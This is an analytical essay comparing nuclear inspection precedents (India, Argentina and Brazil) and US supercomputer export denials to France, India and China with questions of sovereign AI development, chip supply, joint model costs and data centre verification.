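India was to some extent more willing to join treaties that treated everyone alike, as it should have been if discrimination was its real objection. It signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened to other countries. In September 1996 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for every member and requires members to admit international inspectors to military and industrial sites. India then declared a chemical weapons stockpile and destroyed it by 2009.

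In August 1996, however, India had blocked the comprehensive test ban, which also applied the same rule to every member. It argued that the established powers had finished their testing and could keep improving their weapons in laboratories. It also called the requirement that India ratify the treaty before it could take effect an infringement of its sovereignty. Chemical weapons mattered far less to India's security than the nuclear option did, so the two decisions may reflect the weapons' military value as much as India's concern for fairness.

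In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade. In return, India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. It listed 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some under construction, as civilian and excluded its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium for weapons. The IAEA's board approved the arrangement in August 2008, and the main exporting countries lifted their restrictions the next month.

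The Communist parties withdrew their support from Singh's government over the deal, which they said would tie India's foreign policy to Washington's. The government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. Decades of speeches against unequal treaties may have helped to make the vote close, but they had not made inspection politically impossible.

Under its civil nuclear deal with the United States, India got foreign fuel and reactors without signing the NPT, and inspectors got no access to its weapons programme. Critics argued that imported uranium would free India's own supply for bombs. The deal is good evidence that a state with a completed weapons programme can accept inspection of its civilian plants, but no evidence that it will accept limits on its weapons.

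### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both refused to join the NPT and built uranium enrichment plants outside safeguards. Argentina's ambassador to the United Nations, José María Ruda, called the treaty the "disarmament of the disarmed". Silva and Mallmann (2019), in *Revisiting NPT Membership*, describe two motives: resentment of great powers that wanted to freeze the distribution of power, and competition between the two neighbours for regional leadership.

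It is disputed whether Argentina wanted a bomb. In his book chapter *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, Hymans concludes that hardly any significant Argentine politician or official did. He also argues that until the 1990s foreign pressure mostly drove the Argentines to acquire the technologies that the North Americans wanted to deny them. Part of his evidence is a box of secret papers from the military period that a senior nuclear official kept in his basement. *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), a letter to *The Nonproliferation Review*, challenges a similar conclusion by the Argentine ambassador Julio Carasales. It accepts that no executive decree ordered a bomb, but says that it "stretches credulity" to infer that no programme existed. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme and dug a shaft that looked suitable for a test, which President Fernando Collor publicly closed in 1990.

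The two countries accepted inspection gradually. Nuclear officials cooperated before their presidents did, and in the 1980s, after civilians replaced the generals, each president invited the other to see plants that had been secret. Diplomats on both sides also believed that closer nuclear relations would ease international pressure to join the NPT, so mutual inspection began partly as a way to protect their independence from the global regime.

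In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An agreement signed that December brought in the IAEA, which applies full safeguards in both countries and can refer violations to the Security Council. The agreement took effect in March 1994, according to the NTI, an American non-profit organisation. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* reports 77 facilities under regular inspection, including five power plants.

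An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that neighbours make good inspectors because each has a natural motive to stop the other from getting a bomb. It also credits the change in political climate with a tenfold increase in economic cooperation, though much of that increase is probably due to Mercosur, the regional trade bloc founded in 1991. Both governments wanted trade and foreign technology, and would have had reason to settle the nuclear issue even without such a well-designed inspection system.

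Brazil still limits what inspectors can see. In 2004 it kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant hidden behind panels to protect industrial secrets. The IAEA accepted a compromise under which inspectors could check the uranium entering and leaving the plant and some of the equipment around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. Brazil and Argentina have also both declined the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites.

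In a dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy, Costa describes Brazil's turn in the 2000s towards technological autonomy and international status. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil therefore refused new inspections while it was pursuing independence with renewed interest, but it kept the inspections it had already accepted.

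### Fear and pride

Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. American and other estimates in the 1960s predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, yet three decades later there were fewer than ten, by Hymans's count in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*. He attributes the few exceptions to how their leaders saw the nation.

Hymans argues that the bomb seems an absolute necessity to leaders he calls "oppositional nationalists". These leaders feel fear because they think their nation is naturally at odds with a foreign enemy, and pride because they think it is at least that enemy's equal. A leader who feels only the fear tends to turn to an ally for protection. In France in the early 1950s, for example, supporters and opponents of the bomb feared Germany about equally, but only the supporters were confident that France could stand up to it alone.

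Hymans calls national pride without an enemy "sportsmanlike" nationalism, and he applies the term to Argentina's leaders. They rejected the NPT and wanted their own nuclear technology but saw no use for a bomb. If Hymans is right, a government can refuse inspectors out of pride even when it does not want a bomb.

Hymans measures these attitudes by counting how leaders describe the outside world in major speeches. In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) he applies the method to 30 years of Australian speeches. Two prime ministers, John Gorton and William McMahon, scored high on both fear and pride. Gorton was the only prime minister in the study who tried to get a bomb, and McMahon tried to stop him. An article by Hymans published by Smith College quotes Indian Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee on the 1998 tests: "there was no need for much thought. We just have to do it."

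The Australian result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because Hymans revised the theory to fit it. He first thought that fear of an enemy was enough to make a leader seek the bomb. In Australia he found that every prime minister from Robert Menzies to McMahon feared Asian communism, but only Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. He then added pride to the theory on the flight to New Delhi. The correction was sensible, but it means Australia cannot also serve as an independent test of the theory.

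He also did not choose his countries at random. He picked two that had built the bomb and two that had not, partly because he knew the languages, and added India after its 1998 tests. Vajpayee's psychology may explain why India tested that year, but earlier governments had spent decades making the tests possible. Leaders' speeches are also an imperfect guide to their private feelings, since they may use nationalist language to win votes.

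Other scholars explain the same history without psychology. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, look at how threatened a state is, how strong it is compared with its adversaries and how well its allies protect it. Etel Solingen emphasises domestic politics and finds that coalitions favouring an open economy tend to reject nuclear weapons. These explanations are hard to separate from Hymans's, because leaders who fear an enemy often face a real one. Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008), in *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, rank Hymans's and Solingen's books among the best research in the field but note "a tendency to overinterpret evidence".

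Hymans also doubts that treaties did much to limit proliferation, because most leaders never wanted the nuclear weapons the NPT forbids. Many governments may likewise sign a cap on frontier AI training because they don't want to do the training it would forbid. AI is a harder case in one respect, since nearly every government wants the technology for ordinary civilian uses.

### What varied between the cases

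The offers differed at least as much as the governments' attitudes to independence did.

| Case | Equal treatment | Inspectors | Industrial secrets | Programme at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | No, the US would keep its bombs during the transition | An international authority that also ran the plants | Exposed | Bomb under development | Refused |
| Britain, 1963 and 1968 | Test ban equal; NPT favoured Britain | None required | Safe | Hydrogen bomb complete | Joined both |
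| France, 1963 and 1968 | Test ban equal; NPT favoured France | None required | Safe | No hydrogen bomb until August 1968 | Refused both |
| India, 1968 | No | IAEA at all nuclear plants | Partly exposed | Weapons option open | Refused |
| India, 2008 | Special terms | IAEA at listed civilian plants | Military sites excluded | Bomb complete | Accepted |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Yes, between the two | Each other, then the IAEA | Partly protected | Enrichment achieved, no bomb | Accepted |

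Britain accepted international constraints in the 1960s, France in 1992 and India, in part, in 2008. Each had already completed the programme that the constraints might have prevented, which helps to explain why it joined. Argentina and Brazil fit this pattern only if their goal was enrichment rather than a bomb. The Soviet Union fits it badly, since it went on resisting inspectors for decades after its first nuclear test in 1949. If AI followed the same pattern, states might agree to limits mainly after they had built the systems those limits were meant to prevent.

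Unequal rules mattered most to the countries they disadvantaged. Britain did not object to the NPT, which gave it privileges as one of five recognised nuclear-weapon states, while India and Argentina objected for decades. Argentina and Brazil first agreed to inspect each other on equal terms, and only then accepted IAEA inspection and eventually the NPT, which both had denounced. This suggests that two middle powers might accept inspection by each other before they accept it from an international body, although few pairs of countries are as evenly matched.

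Industrial secrecy was easier to accommodate than states' objections to unequal treatment. The compromise at Resende worked because inspectors could learn most of what they needed by measuring uranium. Whether inspectors could learn as much about a data centre without seeing model weights or code is a technical question.

These cases are few, and they are unrepresentative because they are the famous ones. Researchers write much more about countries that built bombs or fought over treaties than about the dozens that accepted safeguards with little fuss. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a review of the research, emphasises that even the basic facts are uncertain because governments hide abandoned programmes. The decisions also influenced one another. France reacted to the Nassau agreement, and Argentina and Brazil watched each other closely.

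Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and strategies, and putting less weight on the outcome. That seems right for the other cases too, because with so few decisions and four or five possible explanations, almost any explanation can be made to fit.

Adding other countries would change the pattern. Sweden explored building a bomb, gave up the idea and signed the NPT in 1968. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

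## Supercomputers refused to France and India

Designing nuclear weapons takes a lot of calculation, and in the 1960s the fastest computers were American. The United States could therefore try to slow another country's weapons programme by refusing to license computer exports. It refused France in 1965 and, in part, India in 1987, and both governments paid for computers of their own. These refusals are the closest precedents for the American withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026, although France and India were denied only new machines and could keep using the ones they already owned.

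### What France could not buy

The American policy was aimed at France's nuclear force. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) opposed new nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk wrote that the government should deny France anything that would significantly help it build an independent force, but should take "equally great pains" not to deny it anything else. Two computer sales were already waiting for a decision, and Rusk was not sure that blocking them would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade.

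The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) was interested in the CDC 6600, which the American company Control Data released in 1964. It was about three times as fast as the previous record holder, IBM's Stretch. According to Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, the United States refused an export licence in May 1965. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise under which the CEA's civilian side could buy advanced American computers but its weapons division could not. The civilian side got a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and a large IBM machine in 1968.

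The ban on computers for weapons design lasted much longer. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* recounts that President Nixon secretly began helping the French missile programme and in March 1971 approved a "middle position" on computer exports. Yet in 1975, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that officials' only guidance still forbade such sales. France had meanwhile ordered a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, after Kissinger indicated he would be sympathetic. IBM objected strongly because officials had told it that such sales were forbidden.

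Kissinger rejected their proposal to ask the president to approve the sale, but the following May he recommended an exception himself. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that the French programme was now so advanced that a refusal would only slow it somewhat. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum. By the 1980s French weapons designers were using American Cray supercomputers.

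The refusal probably did little to delay the French hydrogen bomb of 1968. Pierre Billaud, who directed the laboratory that designed French nuclear weapons, recalls in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) that his team already had powerful American computers, including a Stretch. In his view, the obstacle was that nobody had worked out conceptually how to build the weapon.

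### Plan Calcul

In July 1966 President de Gaulle's government approved Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry. By the end of the year it had set up a national company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). The timing suggests that the plan was a response to the American refusal, which certainly helped the case for it.

But the plan was a poor solution to the CEA's problem. Mounier-Kuhn notes that it aimed at mid-range business computers and that its plans for a large machine were very vague. The Debré-Fowler compromise also came within three months of the plan's approval, so the civilian laboratory was about to get its American computer anyway. The government had another reason to act, because General Electric had taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, after ministers had argued for months about how to rescue it.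 Without the refusal, France would probably still have had a computer plan, though perhaps a later or smaller one.

Chauty (1975), in *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique*, a report to the French Senate, gives figures for public aid to computing and for CII's growth:

| Year | Public aid (million francs) | CII revenue (million francs) | CII share of French market |
|---|---|---|---|
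| 1967 | 100 | 234 | 3% |
| 1970 | 179 | 358 | 4% |
| 1972 | 193 | 650 | 7.1% |
| 1974 | 310 | 1,450 | 12% |

The aid came to about 1.37 billion francs (roughly $270 million at the exchange rates of the time) from 1967 to 1974, not counting 1969, for which Chauty gives no figure. This total excludes what ministries spent on CII's computers, which was a large part of the support. CII's share of the computers in state administrations rose from 16.5 per cent in January 1971 to 34 per cent in January 1975, when IBM still had 36 per cent.

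*Plan Calcul* (2022), a history of the programme, argues that the government wanted a normal industrial company but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. Even so, it did not make every strategic user buy French computers, and an appeal to national security could evidently protect a foreign supplier as well as a domestic one. Mounier-Kuhn's *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* describes how the government let air defence officers keep IBM after they warned that changing their system would endanger national security, while civilian air traffic controllers had to switch to CII's incompatible computers.

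CII never made a computer that could compete with Control Data's fastest machines. It built one of its early computers under licence from an American design. Its most powerful model, the Iris 80, reached customers in the early 1970s and sold about a hundred units. Mounier-Kuhn judges it comparable to an IBM machine announced in 1964. When the Iris 80 reached customers, Control Data was already selling the CDC 7600, which was several times faster than the computer the CEA had originally wanted.

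France was never short of American computers in general. In 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. The export ban was narrow, so the case is limited evidence about a country that loses access to a whole technology.

### Unidata and the merger with Honeywell

In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a partnership called Unidata, to develop and sell a common range of computers. In May 1975 Michel d'Ornano, the French industry minister, announced that CII would leave the partnership and merge with Honeywell-Bull, the former Machines Bull, which the American company Honeywell controlled.

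D'Ornano told parliament that the government wanted to safeguard national independence and build a competitive industrial group. Under the deal, French shareholders would raise their stake in Honeywell-Bull from 34 to 53 per cent, and French managers would run the merged company. He argued that CII would have been a junior partner if it had integrated fully with Siemens and Philips. The government also believed that a computer company needed at least 10 per cent of the world market to be profitable. It put the merged group's share at 11 per cent and thought that even a fully integrated European industry would fall short of that threshold.

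The same goal of independence had therefore justified a national company in 1966 and an American partner in 1975. Time magazine described the merger as an American takeover. Chauty was less sure, and thought the new company's independence would depend largely on a committee that was to coordinate its products with Honeywell's. The committee could only make recommendations, but whichever company had the higher revenue would hold the majority.

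Company interests also worked against Unidata. The Compagnie générale d'électricité, a shareholder in CII, competed with Siemens in electrical and telephone equipment, and its chairman, Ambroise Roux, lobbied hard against the European venture. As in the fighter programmes, a national company's fear of a strong foreign rival hindered shared development, even though governments favoured it in principle.

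Chauty's list of the costs of leaving adds up to 2.34 billion francs: 125 million for Honeywell's shares, 1.2 billion in subsidies for the merged company, 765 million to cover CII's accounts until the merger and 250 million to finish its large computers. This is well above the recorded aid of the previous eight years, although inflation accounts for some of the difference. The government also promised 4 billion francs of public orders. Chauty supported the merger but blamed the crisis on officials who had neglected sales, and he warned against "narrow nationalist views" in a worldwide business.

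Bull eventually did supply the French weapons programme. In 2005 it installed a supercomputer called Tera-10 for the CEA, with processors made by Intel.

### India and the Cray

In the mid-1980s India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the weather, including the monsoon. American officials worried that it might also help India design nuclear weapons or missiles.

The United States only partly refused to sell India a supercomputer. In November 1987 India's junior foreign minister, K. Natwar Singh, told parliament that the United States would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the more powerful X-MP/24, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). He said the smaller model used identical processors and met India's needs. India bought it and used it for weather forecasting. The usual account, that the United States refused and India built its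 own machine, also appears in *Supercomputing in India* by the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which built the Indian machine.

Arms-control specialists in the American government held up the sale of another Cray, and India eventually withdrew from the negotiations, angry at having to give up control over how it used the computer. India had obtained one American supercomputer and rejected the terms for another, so it was not completely cut off.

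The government founded C-DAC in 1988 and asked it to build a computer with a peak speed of more than 1,000 megaflops (a billion calculations a second). Its budget was $10 million, about the price of the Cray, according to a press report reproduced in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

C-DAC's target was four or five times the peak speed of the X-MP/14. According to the press report, a later PARAM had 28 times the power of the Cray that India had agreed to buy. Such comparisons overstate PARAM's performance, because it linked many cheap processors and could reach its peak speed only when all of them were busy at once. A Cray had a few very fast processors, which suited the weather programs of the time much better. PARAM was still a remarkable result for the money, and far closer to what the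 United States had refused than anything CII made.

No foreign government could restrict what Indian scientists ran on PARAM, but India still depended on a British company, Inmos, for the machine's processors.

India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that Cray was selling more advanced machines in India seven years after the denial. C-DAC had by then sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad. Its director, Vijay Bhatkar, questioned whether India should let Cray back in and said that the Americans did not want an Indian supercomputer industry to develop. He may have been right, but the programme India had started because it could not import the computer it wanted had also given C-DAC a product to protect from imports.

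The refusal seems to have mattered more in India than in France. C-DAC set out to build the kind of computer that the United States would not sell, at about the same price and on a short deadline. Indian engineers would probably have built a supercomputer eventually anyway. India's National Aerospace Laboratories had built a small parallel computer in 1986, before C-DAC existed, and cheap microprocessors were making such machines practical for many countries. But the dispute with Washington brought the engineers money and political support sooner.

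### China after 2015

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. It also restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which it said had contributed to work on nuclear explosives.

China responded in June 2016 by unveiling Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors and cost about 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million). It ran the standard speed test at 93 petaflops, compared with 34 for Tianhe-2. China could respond so quickly because its engineers had already worked on that family of processors for about a decade and had used an earlier version in a supercomputer in 2011.

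The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better measure of the restriction's effect. Its engineers replaced the Intel accelerators, which did most of the calculation, with Chinese chips, but they finished about two years later than planned and kept Intel's main processors. TaihuLight was also weaker than its headline speed suggested. The older Tianhe-2 was still faster on a second test, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory.

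China had more money, more engineers and a more mature programme than France or India had when they were refused supercomputers. The restriction seems to have sped up China's move to domestic chips and delayed one important machine, but it did not start the effort.

### Whether the refusals changed attitudes to control

France rejected the test ban and India rejected the NPT before the United States refused them supercomputers, so the refusals cannot explain those decisions. The United States imposed the restrictions because of the two countries' nuclear programmes. Their attitudes did not clearly harden after the refusals.

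France accepted a compromise in 1966 that let it buy computers for civilian research but not for weapons design, which gave both governments most of what they wanted. The United States could not get much more than that in return for a computer. In 1975 some American officials wanted France to sign the test ban in exchange for the CDC 7600. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought France was extremely unlikely to agree, because the treaty mattered much more than one computer. They thought a concession on nuclear exports was more feasible, but doubted that a single sale gave them enough leverage.

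Kissinger was more hopeful, suggesting that the sale could make France more helpful in tightening guidelines on nuclear exports. The two governments were then arguing over a French plan to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which can extract plutonium for weapons. The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* quotes the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, dismissing the American campaign as "tendentious". France announced in December 1976 that it would stop selling reprocessing plants, and it abandoned the Pakistani contract in 1978. By then the United States had pressed hard on the issue for years, so the computer was at most a small part of the reason.

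India's withdrawal from the second Cray deal is better evidence that a state may reject outside control for the sake of independence. PARAM probably made the decision easier by giving India an alternative. But one supplier had imposed the conditions on one buyer, which is close to the unequal treatment India had always objected to. Even so, India accepted the inspectors required by the chemical weapons treaty years later.

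The Chinese case suggests that restrictions can also make a country's computing less visible to outsiders. Chinese centres had long entered their best machines in the TOP500, a voluntary public ranking of supercomputers. After the United States widened its restrictions in 2019 and 2021, the centres stopped entering their newest and fastest machines, and foreign researchers had to use technical papers and conference talks to estimate their performance. The ranking had let outsiders see much of China's most powerful computing without inspections, though it was never a safety arrangement.

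## How compute and software differ from military hardware

A country that wants another fighter, satellite or supercomputer has to build or buy it. An AI system also needs chips, buildings and electricity, but the model itself is a file that can be copied. The history of military hardware is therefore a better guide to data centres than to the models that run in them.

### Copying a model

Once a jointly developed model is trained, each partner can take a full copy of the weights at almost no cost. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Partners in a joint fighter programme still have to pay for every aircraft after the design is finished, and they argue about whose factories will build them.

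Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users in each country. Partners can therefore split the training cost and each pay for their own use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes this part of its case for a joint programme of middle powers.

Copying also weakens a partner's veto. Germany could block British sales of the Typhoon for years, but a country that holds a model's weights can run them without its partners' approval. Even a partner that paid a tenth of the cost could operate the model independently once it had the weights and the chips to run them. A government that cares about sovereignty should find this arrangement easier to accept than a share in a joint aircraft.

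A country that is far ahead of its partners has more to lose by sharing a model. The United States sold the F-35 to its allies but kept the source code. If it gave them a model's weights, it would be handing over the valuable part. It also could not take the weights back after a dispute, or prevent their theft from a careless ally. Because weights can be copied, joint development suits countries of similar ability better, and the leader has a good reason to sell access instead.

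Every extra copy of a model is a problem for safety rules, because it could be stolen and the government holding it could remove its safeguards.

### Losing access

Nobody can recall model weights that a country already holds. Remote access to a model, however, can end within hours, whereas a fleet of fighters cut off from spare parts would decline over months. In June 2026, for example, an American export control directive led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model for all users about 72 hours after launch, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026).

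Fear of a sudden cut-off is a strong argument against renting but a weak one for building alone, because a government can also protect itself by downloading an open model and buying some chips, or by joining a programme that gives every partner a copy of the model.

Open models may not be a permanent solution. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses. The licence cannot physically prevent such use, but a defence ministry may not want to depend on software it has no right to use. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to press developers not to publish their most capable models, which would leave countries that rely on open models further behind.

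Downloaded weights also give little protection if they run on a foreign company's computers. Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that 90 per cent of the British government's cloud spending goes to large American providers, and that fees and technical barriers make it hard to leave them. Boost has a commercial interest in making these claims because he sells an alternative.

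Some safety proposals would let outsiders switch off chips that a country owns. Under "offline licensing", a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found offline licensing in three and kill switches in four. A government that bought chips to be independent would have good reason to refuse either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would stop one supplier from using a safety mechanism in a trade dispute, though the chip's owner would still give up some control.

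### How quickly models and chips age

Fighter aircraft stay in service for decades, while AI models fall behind newer ones within months. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the best open models were about three months behind closed ones in certain capabilities and more than six months behind overall. A country that stopped training new models would still have its last one, but that model would soon be much worse than those its neighbours were renting.

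Chips age more slowly. The Russian technology site iXBT reports estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch estimates that the combined capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. It puts the theoretical capacity of one Nvidia GB300 chip at eight times that of the older H200, but in a test with one real AI model the GB300 managed about half of what Epoch had predicted. Epoch expects the next generation to bring a much smaller gain, of about 2.2 times.

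Buyers have switched to newer chips just as fast. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, although the industry still uses it as its unit of measurement, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months. At that rate, two years after a country bought a machine equal to the world's best, the best would be more than six times as fast. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A country that had 1 per cent of that capacity and bought nothing for two years would end up with about 0.1 per cent.

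Governments therefore have to pay for independence in AI again with each generation of models. This favours sharing, because partners save each time. But partners can also leave each time they plan a new model, and renting becomes more tempting to a finance ministry that has paid for two generations and is asked to fund a third.

AI systems become outdated quickly, so a government that paused training for two years while its rivals continued would fall far behind. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so after it has lost its commercial value, so an agreement would have to cover old weights as well as new ones.

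### A few firms make the chips

Even a wholly domestic model runs on chips that depend on a few foreign companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

The chips themselves are mostly in the United States. Epoch AI has measured national shares in several ways:

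| What Epoch AI counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI computing power ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Location of large clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% |

The figures in the first row are the most recent, from October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, they come from customs records and include the chips that China makes itself. The figures leave about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new computing power from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses the same data.

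The ownership figures exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of ownership at about 11 per cent when measured by electricity use. This is higher than its share of computing power, probably because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The report forecasts that Europe will have around 5 per cent of world compute in 2031 and China around 15 per cent.

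China shows how hard it is to escape this dependence. It has strong AI developers, a large chip industry and a government willing to pay, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory that China itself will supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

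If China cannot yet achieve supply independence in chips, a middle power building alone has no realistic chance of it. A group might do a little better, since a partnership that included the Netherlands and South Korea would have some bargaining power through ASML and two of the three memory makers.

The concentration of chip production in a few factories also makes safety rules easier to enforce, because inspectors could count chips there. But countries that control the chip supply would have far more influence over a tracking system than countries that buy chips. Buyers could object to the system as unequal, as India and Argentina did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

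### Dividing the work

Training a model is hard to divide among partners in proportion to what each pays, which is how governments tried to divide the work on fighters. Training is a single calculation in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so developers like to keep the chips close together. Design decisions also depend on one another, and a small team usually makes them. Five national laboratories could not each design a fifth of a model, just as Dassault and Airbus could not both lead the design of the same fighter.

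Other jobs are easier to divide. Partners can collect and label data in their own languages, test the finished model and adapt it for their own hospitals or courts. Data centres are the easiest to divide. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each, and every one could run its own copy of a joint model. A host country gets a visible national asset without having to win an argument about the design, much as Germany, Italy and Spain each got ground facilities for Galileo. The combat cloud outlasted the joint Franco-German fighter for a similar reason.

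A data centre is less attractive to host than an aircraft factory because it employs few people. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* cites an American investment of $300 million in African data centres that created roughly 100 direct jobs. It also estimates that a cluster of 1,024 chips would emit about 14,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid and about 400 tonnes on Sweden's. Giving each partner an equal share of the chips would often mean putting some of them on high-carbon grids. Governments that care about jobs and skills would probably compete instead for the research laboratory, which, unlike the chips, cannot be divided.

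Engineers are working on ways to train models across distant sites with much less communication between the sites. If these methods work well at the largest scale, partners could also divide the training among themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the same methods would make limits on training harder to enforce, since anyone evading the limits could use many small sites instead of one large one.

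### What two countries would pay

An invented example shows how copying and ageing affect cost. Two countries each want a system that would cost €40 billion to develop alone. Each would also spend €20 billion on production if the system is an aircraft, or €5 billion a year on running it if it is a model. Under the square-root rule from the arms business, joint development by two partners costs 1.41 times as much as a national programme, which comes to €56.6 billion, or €28.3 billion each. A model needs replacing every two years, so the countries would pay for development five times over ten years.

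| Cost to each country (€ billion) | Alone | Joint | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 60 | 48.3 | 11.7 (20%) |
| Model, first two years | 50 | 38.3 | 11.7 (23%) |
| Model, ten years | 250 | 191.4 | 58.6 (23%) |

Over ten years, sharing saves each country five times as much on the model as on the aircraft, although the percentage saved is only slightly higher. But if either country used somebody else's open model, it would pay only the €50 billion to run it. The joint programme costs each country €141 billion more than that, which is a lot to pay to avoid depending on foreign developers. Britain gave up its plan for a national satellite navigation system, which was likely to cost no more than £5 billion, when GPS was available.

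The example probably overstates how much of the cost recurs. Buildings and power connections last much longer than two years, and old chips are still useful for running models. If each later generation cost half as much as the first, the saving over ten years would fall to about €35 billion. But frontier costs are rising. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading cluster would rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion.

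Nobody has tested the square-root rule on AI models. Part of the extra cost of joint weapons comes from duplicated production lines and national versions of the same equipment. Partners developing software together could avoid most of that cost, but they would still have disputes over design and leadership.

Delay is a bigger threat to the saving. The average delay of 11 months in Britain's joint defence programmes matters little for an aircraft that serves for decades. It matters more if a model is worth having only until the next generation is due two years later. In that case, a national model that arrives on time costs €40 billion for 24 months of use, or €1.7 billion a month. A joint model that arrives 11 months late costs each partner €28.3 billion for 13 months, or €2.2 billion a month. On these figures, any delay of more than about seven months cancels the saving on development. Partners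 in a joint model would therefore need to make decisions much faster than partners in a fighter programme usually do.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

Verification also works differently for compute and for software. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and must shed the heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts can see from space: very large buildings with flat, pale roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. Repeated images also show construction progress. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a middle power without spy satellites could also check on other countries.

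Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains, but analysts can make a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment, company statements and chip data. Chinese centres may have stopped entering their best machines in the public ranking of supercomputers, but they cannot easily hide buildings of this size.

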